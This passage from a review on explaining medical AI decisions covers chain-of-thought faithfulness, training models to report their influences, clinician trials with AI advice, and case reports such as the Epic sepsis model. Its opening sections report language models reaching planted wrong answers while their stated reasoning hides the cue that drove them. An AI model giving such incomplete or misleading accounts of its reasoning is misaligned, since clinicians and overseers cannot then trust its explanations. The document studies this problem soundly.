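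Two doctors reviewed 197 altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. The evidence against the stated reasoning is therefore that it did not reflect the change. Even that omission is sometimes harmless, since a patient's age may be irrelevant to the question.

The results apply best to questions that a model can answer without written steps. The steps may matter much more in a long dose calculation, where the model needs each intermediate number to find the next. If a model cannot reach its answer without the written steps, the answer must depend on something in them. They are therefore better evidence of the model's reasons than a justification written afterwards, although they can still leave out something that influenced the answer.

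Linzmayer and Elhadad showed how a cue can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. They took 40 reasoning chains in which R1-14B had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each chain at several points, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish its answer 30 times from each point. Because the cue was gone, it could affect the new answers only through the existing reasoning.

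The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the chain after an invented claim, but only about 70% of the way through after an assertion. The written reasoning affected the answer, but it also carried the influence of a cue that a reader could not see in it. The researchers had no matching test of chains written without a cue, so part of the later rise may reflect models' tendency to settle on an answer near the end.

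### Unfaithful or merely incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They argue that a model's computation is spread over a huge number of internal variables, so any description in sentences must leave something out, though the reasons it does state may still be accurate.

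In tests of three small models, when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Replacing the chains that omitted the hint with an ellipsis often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model. This shows that the chains affected the answers, but not that they described the models' reasons correctly.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that individual chains of thought are incomplete. But a doctor normally reads only one response. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

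Their distinction is useful but does not solve the practical problem. Someone who reads a medical argument that doesn't mention the hint will expect the model to give the same answer without the hint. That expectation is wrong even if every reason the model gave did affect the answer.

Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and point out that such a chain may still help a reader check the answer. If a model recommends a transfer to intensive care and cites a lactate of 5 and a systolic pressure of 85, a doctor can look up both values and judge whether they justify the transfer. The argument may be sound even if the model based its advice on a hint. But the doctor can't learn from it whether the model would change its advice if one of those values turned out to be wrong. Experiments with people are needed to find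 out whether radiologists and other professionals make such checks.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Researchers have begun training models to give more faithful reasons, but they lack correct explanations to use as examples. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore used "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which are more likely to pass faithfulness tests than the model's original ones but may not be fully faithful.

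Cheah and colleagues avoided the need for examples by rewarding a property they could measure. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and recorded whether it changed the model's answer. The model then explained its answer and received

reward = 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or omitted one that had not; otherwise 0

For example, a model might be asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation is rewarded only if it mentions that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation is rewarded only if it leaves the word out. The researchers used equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions, so always mentioning the insertion would be rewarded only half the time.

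When the insertions were random words, training raised the correlation between an insertion's influence and the model's mention of it from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For biased hints, the paper reports correlations of 0.66 and 0.61, respectively. It gives the same figures, to three decimal places, for a different task in which the models only had to predict whether a hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

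The training carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on biased hints, and the other combinations did worse. Like the heatmaps in the previous section, explanations trained this way may therefore miss an influence that nobody anticipated. The researchers also measured each insertion's effect only once, before training. Some of those measurements may have become inaccurate as the model changed, so the gains may partly reflect answers moving closer to the old measurements.

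Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of experiments on themselves. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without hints. A copy of the model learned to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Its predictions were completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before this training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 58.1%, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself.

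These predictions are closer to faithful explanations than ordinary stated reasons are, because the training compares them with the effect of an actual change. But they covered only simple hints and answers given without a chain of thought. A hospital could also remove a known hint and run the model again, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers for training. Li and colleagues see these self-reports as a fast complement to direct experiments, and say that people in high-stakes settings must always check them with more rigorous methods.

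## Experiments with the people who receive recommendations

A recommendation affects a patient only through what a doctor does with it. An explanation might persuade doctors to follow more of the correct advice or help them reject more of the wrong advice. It might also make wrong advice more convincing and so increase overreliance, which means following wrong recommendations. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without explanations. An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful to the model, so these experiments do not replace the tests in the previous two sections.

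### Drug doses for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, and decades of research have not settled the best doses. A system called the AI Clinician recommends doses of both. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, using reinforcement learning to look for the doses that led to the best outcomes.

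In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients, a doctor saw only the patient's record. For others, the doctor also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with a simple feature attribution.

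The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made no measurable difference. Compared with prescriptions based on the record alone, the fluid dose shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour with the plain recommendation and 85 ml with the explained one. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with either. The researchers suggest that the plain recommendation may already have had as much influence as any advice could, or that the explanation was too basic to persuade anyone. Several doctors complained that the inputs listed in the explanation made no physiological sense.

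Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the experiment could measure influence on doctors' prescriptions but not whether the prescriptions improved. Even if the explanation had moved doctors further towards the AI's doses, that alone would not have meant better prescriptions.

A second experiment therefore included advice that was clearly bad. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin in a hospital's simulation suite. The researchers made up the recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. Each doctor prescribed treatment, saw a recommendation with four explanations, and could then change the prescription. The explanations covered important inputs, training examples, expected mortality and the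 difference in value between possible actions.

If doctors use explanations to catch bad advice, they should look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe. The doctors looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice, but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect.

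The final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), so the doctors did not follow the unsafe advice blindly. For fluid, the distances were similar (155 and 171 ml an hour). These distances also depend on how extreme each recommendation was, and every doctor saw the explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped anyone reject unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite another study that came closer to testing this. It used a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, and explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations.

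In the first sepsis experiment, the doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed advice that came with an explanation, nor did the ratings in the second experiment predict how much the doctors looked at each explanation.

### Insulin doses and deliberately faulty explanations

Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used a neural network to recommend insulin doses since December 2022. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes the explanation layer that He, Ying and colleagues (2026) added to it. The layer extends Shapley values to pairs of inputs, so it could show that two signs matter more together, as in our intensive-care example. Clinicians who click on a recommended dose can see the ten most important items.

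The researchers also constrained the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. One patient's pre-lunch insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the constraint, the explanation showed it raising the dose. The researchers had changed only the explanation method, not the network. If the network really did lower the dose because of this combination, the original explanation was a useful warning of a fault that the new one hides.

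Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients three times, at least a week apart. They worked first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

| Help | Average error, units of insulin | Confidence, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
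| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explanation than without any AI, but not significantly more accurate than with the recommended dose alone. Most of the benefit went to the four junior clinicians. Since everyone received the explanations last, some of the improvement may have come from practice with the same cases.

For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with faulty ones by shuffling the items and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be plausible. The clinicians did not know about the change. The benefit of AI help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

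This shows that the content of the explanations mattered, but it is hard to say how. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who chose the same dose but felt less sure of it after reading a nonsense explanation would get a lower score, even though doubt is a sensible reaction to nonsense. The recommended doses also came from the usual network, so the experiment tested whether a bad explanation makes ordinary advice less useful. It did not test whether clinicians can use a good explanation to recognize bad advice.

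### Diagnosis with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the second of these in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the results. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. According to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), from the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, the participants worked at hospitals in 13 states, and each series of cases included three with systematically biased predictions.

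Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Adding a heatmap of the chest X-ray areas the model relied on brought the gain to 4.4 points.

The biased models relied on irrelevant information. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help them regain it. The test was fairly favourable to the heatmaps, because they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80.

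A clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that the model is responding to age, that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia in this patient, and that the prediction therefore deserves less weight. Jabbour similarly said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

### Two melanoma studies

Explanations in medical language might be easier to use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks for features dermatologists use to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. If it detects at least two melanoma features, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, it diagnoses melanoma. It names the features and outlines them on the image. The system is a concept bottleneck with a very simple final rule,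 although an opaque network still detects the features.

The study had three phases, in which clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Their average balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they identified correctly) was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%, respectively. The increase from 72.3% to 73.2%, based on 116 clinicians, was not statistically significant, but the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%.

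A year later, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with the system's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

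Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results. In the second study, the dermatologists did not have to rate their trust and confidence for every image. The system was also more accurate and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, instead of every feature it had detected. The dermatologists received the explanation when they saw each image for the second time, but the researchers think this order is unlikely to have helped because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

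They had also changed the system to improve its accuracy, giving it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. The features it showed were therefore no longer steps in reaching the diagnosis, as they had been in the first system. Dermatologists' accuracy improved more clearly with the second system. Too much else differed between the studies to credit this change, but the result shows that an explanation can help dermatologists even if the diagnosis was not computed from it.

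### How average accuracy and trust can hide overreliance

In the first melanoma study, the clinicians agreed with the system more often when they saw explanations, for both correct and incorrect diagnoses. They agreed with incorrect diagnoses 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points, so explanations may have increased overreliance substantially or not at all.

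An improvement in average accuracy cannot settle this. For a yes-or-no decision, a person is right after following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o*)

Here *p* is the share of recommendations that are correct, *a* is the share of correct recommendations that people follow, and *o* is the share of wrong recommendations that they follow. The last of these measures overreliance. In this invented example, explanations make people follow more advice of both kinds:

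| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy if 90% of advice is correct | Accuracy if 50% of advice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 40% | 78% | 70% |
| With explanations | 90% | 80% | 83% | 55% |

With a good model, the explanations double overreliance but still raise accuracy by 5 points, because people gain more on the correct recommendations, which are nine times as common as the incorrect ones. With the weaker model, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by 15 points. The gains and losses cancel out when 80% of the recommendations are correct.

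A hospital could cross that line without noticing. In the second melanoma study, the system's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training data, but 76.9% on images from a clinic it had not been trained on. The results of an experiment that reports only average accuracy therefore apply only to models with about the same error rate as the one tested. If researchers report *a* and *o* separately, a hospital can estimate what would happen with its own error rate. It should also weight errors by the harm they cause, since missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a mole unnecessarily.

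Trust ratings have a different weakness, which is that they can rise because someone trusts every recommendation a little more, without being any better at telling good advice from bad. In the explanation phase of the first melanoma study, the system also displayed how certain it was, but clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for its confident predictions and 6.96 for its uncertain ones. A more useful sign would be a widening gap between trust in correct advice and trust in wrong advice.

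### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

A language model's stated reasons give a doctor more to check than a heatmap does. The last section left open whether doctors make such checks. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

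Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, only the first diagnosis counts as the advice.

| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
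| Chain of thought | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The radiologists who saw a chain of thought did best, scoring a statistically significant 7.2 points higher than the diagnosis-only group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the chain of thought is compared with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a chain of thought as with a bare diagnosis. The chain of thought seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to follow correct advice.

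The formats also differed in how good the advice was. GPT-4 was right on one more case when asked for a chain of thought than when asked for a diagnosis alone, and on three more than when asked for a list, counting only the first diagnosis listed. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant advantage. The radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out many cases where advice made a larger difference. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

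The figure for overreliance with a chain of thought rests on only four cases, because GPT-4 got the other 16 right. That is too few to know how radiologists would react to other convincing mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did poorly because five diagnoses look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. They add that lists may work better with more accurate models, which would include those available now. The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful.

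### Showing people a readable model

Rudin's argument for interpretable models suggests that people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two or eight inputs, such as floor area. The researchers adjusted the models so that both versions predicted the same price for any given apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

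People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely than people who saw a model with hidden weights. The model's prices were badly wrong for unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Surprisingly, people in the first experiment who could see the weights corrected these errors less than those who could not. The result was the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

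In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had overloaded people with detail and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was. The fourth experiment supported this. Without a warning, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting large errors. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, seeing the weights made no difference.

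This is strong evidence that a readable model does not automatically help people catch its mistakes, but weaker evidence about hospitals, because members of the public pricing apartments lack a doctor's knowledge and reasons to be careful. It also suggests that, with either kind of model, a hospital could help doctors catch mistakes by asking for their own judgement first, or by flagging patients who are unlike those in the training data.

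*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested an interpretable image model on professionals. The model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of training images, much like the bird classifier that Rudin describes. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician each estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the matching image parts and heatmaps.

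The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not significant, and some participants did worse. Reactions to the explanations varied widely. One participant went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98%, and another from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Unlike in the sepsis experiments, participants who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, and this link was statistically significant even with only ten participants.

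Nicolson and colleagues also used a measure of reliance that would suit other experiments. They counted a decision as appropriate if the participant relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or didn't rely on it when it was worse. Decisions were appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, participants failed to use a better estimate about twice as often as they relied on a worse one. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so these participants lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Participants normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so the result may not apply to tasks they know well.

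Both of these experiments compare a readable model with the same model with its workings hidden. A hospital, however, chooses between a readable model and an opaque one with added explanations. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (*Critical Empirical Study*, 2021) makes that comparison and reports practical limitations of the added explanations. It stresses the difference between what people say they understand and how they behave when tested. Its findings concern how well people can interpret the models, so they do not show which design would lead doctors to safer decisions.

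There is even less evidence for air traffic control. The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon for Procter and colleagues did not have to accept or reject advice, so we know from their comments which explanations made sense to them, but not whether explanations would improve their decisions. The medical results may not apply to controllers, because the radiologists could take as long as they liked over each case, while a controller has to keep watching other aircraft.

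### What the pooled studies add

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. Three studies found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but two found that explanations of wrong advice reduced trust or understanding.

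A count like this treats small and large effects alike and combines very different kinds of explanation. A study that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect one. The count is still enough to reject the idea that explanations reliably improve medical decisions. Of the 45 studies, 36 were about diagnosis and only three were about prescribing drugs. Only two took place in real clinical settings. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust" instead of more trust, so that clinicians accept advice only when it deserves acceptance.

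The type of explanation may account for some of the variation, but the evidence conflicts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of medical images. In several of them, explanations based on examples or named concepts were associated with better opinions and better measured results. Feature attributions were more often linked to better opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues describe the research they reviewed as methodologically fragile. By contrast, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations containing examples relied more on incorrect recommendations, even though the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

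The largest collection of results covers generative AI in many fields besides medicine. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary) higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

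The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this link as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in the task, the participants or the strength of the AI. They found that AI helped people most in experiments where it outperformed them, so the link could arise if researchers included explanations more often in those experiments. The trials that randomly assign explanations provide better evidence of their effect, and the results are mixed.

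The shortfall of 0.35 could come from people rejecting correct advice, as the sonographers often did, or from following wrong advice, as the clinicians did with the biased models. A hospital needs to know which is happening before it changes its display, because a more persuasive explanation could help people accept correct advice but could also make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

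## Case reports from systems in use

A case report can prove that a particular failure happens and show how people found it, but it cannot show how often such failures happen or which design is safer overall, because people report only the faults they notice. Faults are easier to notice in a readable model, so counting published cases could make readable models look worse than they are.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

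In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still rejected the networks as too risky for real patients.

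A less accurate but readable system learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. The data did not show what would have happened without that treatment, so a system that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

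The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it there by changing one weight.

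Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It had a curve for each of 46 inputs and a surface for each of ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than boosted trees (0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). The model again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk, and it showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. These patients probably received earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve also revealed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

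An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Choosing the new value takes medical judgement, because the data do not contain the risk of untreated patients. The repair may make the model look less accurate in a standard test, since the test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients. Caruana notes in slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the original model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

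An explanation layer could probably have revealed the asthma pattern too, because asthma is a single yes-or-no input. The researchers could also have run a network twice on each patient, with and without asthma, and compared the predicted risks. But they would first have needed a reason to check asthma, whereas they found the problem in the readable rules without looking for it. The case is strong evidence that readable models can expose unsuspected faults to people who know the subject, but it is not strong evidence that only readable models can do so.

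### The word "portable" on an X-ray

Staff use portable X-ray machines for very ill patients, and some of the images have the word "PORTABLE" printed on them. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a neural network that researchers trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Doctors did not use this research model on patients.

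The researchers made heatmaps of the image areas that raised or lowered the network's predictions. In one image of an enlarged heart, the heatmap highlighted the heart, but also the word "PORTABLE" and the marker showing the patient's left side. The results for pneumonia were worse. In one image, the visible sign of pneumonia in the upper right lung lowered the predicted risk, while the word, the markers and the edges of the image raised it. The network still gave the patient a higher risk than 88% of the other patients.

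Rudin writes that this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". In these images, an explanation layer of heatmaps did reveal it. A network that compares parts of an image with training examples might have revealed it too, by matching the corner that contained the word. But the heatmaps could not show how much the network depended on portable X-rays in general, because the NIH data did not record which images were portable.

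Other clues were harder to see in a heatmap. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network could improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was correct more than 99.9% of the time for images from each. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the printed word would not have removed the clue.

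To check whether networks exploited differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues varied each hospital's rate in the training data while keeping the overall rate at 5%. They then tested the networks on new images from the same two hospitals and from a third source in Indiana.

| Pneumonia in training images (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
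| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a more useful clue, the networks performed better on data from the hospitals they were trained on and worse on data from Indiana. This is more convincing evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

Testing a network at another hospital might not reveal that it relies on whether an X-ray was taken with a portable machine, because hospitals everywhere use these machines for very ill patients. The network could perform well in the test and still give doctors little new information, since a colleague had already judged the patient too ill to move.

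### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model used at hundreds of American hospitals had a similar problem. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released it in 2018 to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a proprietary logistic regression. People can normally read such a model, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle to understanding it than complexity.

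University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Part of the gap arose because Epic had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, whereas the researchers left out alerts that came after that point.

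The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

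If Epic had published the formula, doctors could have seen that antibiotics counted towards the score and asked how the model would perform before treatment began. An explanation layer that listed antibiotics among the reasons for an alert would have shown them the same thing. But neither would have produced the figure of 0.53. The researchers needed patients' records and the times of their tests to calculate it, and they found the fault without seeing inside the model.

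The sepsis alerts performed poorly in one hospital, but results varied elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, doctors compared emergency patients whose care teams could see the alerts with patients who received usual care. The alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert can help by speeding up treatment even if the model often ranks patients wrongly.

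Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to interpret than a logistic regression, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own data. The table shows the results when each health system set its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

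| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. Its AUC remained between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. However, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, who made up as many as 30% of sepsis cases at one site.

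A second test was less clear about whether the model relies on clinicians' suspicion. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 hospital visits without showing its scores to staff. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order. The model may still be relying on a doctor's decision to order that test, although the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

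The second version of Epic's sepsis model is more accurate than the first but harder to interpret. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from the less interpretable design. Neither study tested an interpretable model with the same improvements. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

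### COMPAS

Secrecy was also an issue in the dispute over COMPAS, the re-arrest risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Its owner, Northpointe, calculated the scores from 137 questions, including whether a parent had ever been in jail. Race was not one of the questions. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but would not reveal the calculation.

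Rudin considers a case in which staff enter 1% of the answers on COMPAS questionnaires wrongly. With 130 answers and independent errors, 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. The three-rule list that CORELS learned needs only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, so 3% of cases would contain a mistake. A defendant can also check these three facts far more easily than the inputs to a secret formula. The 1% rate is an assumption, and many mistakes would not change a decision, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS seem to be common and have sometimes determined bail decisions.

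Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions in Broward County, Florida, so the longer COMPAS questionnaire gave courts there little or no extra accuracy. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if Northpointe released the formula, and judges could then see the omission at once.

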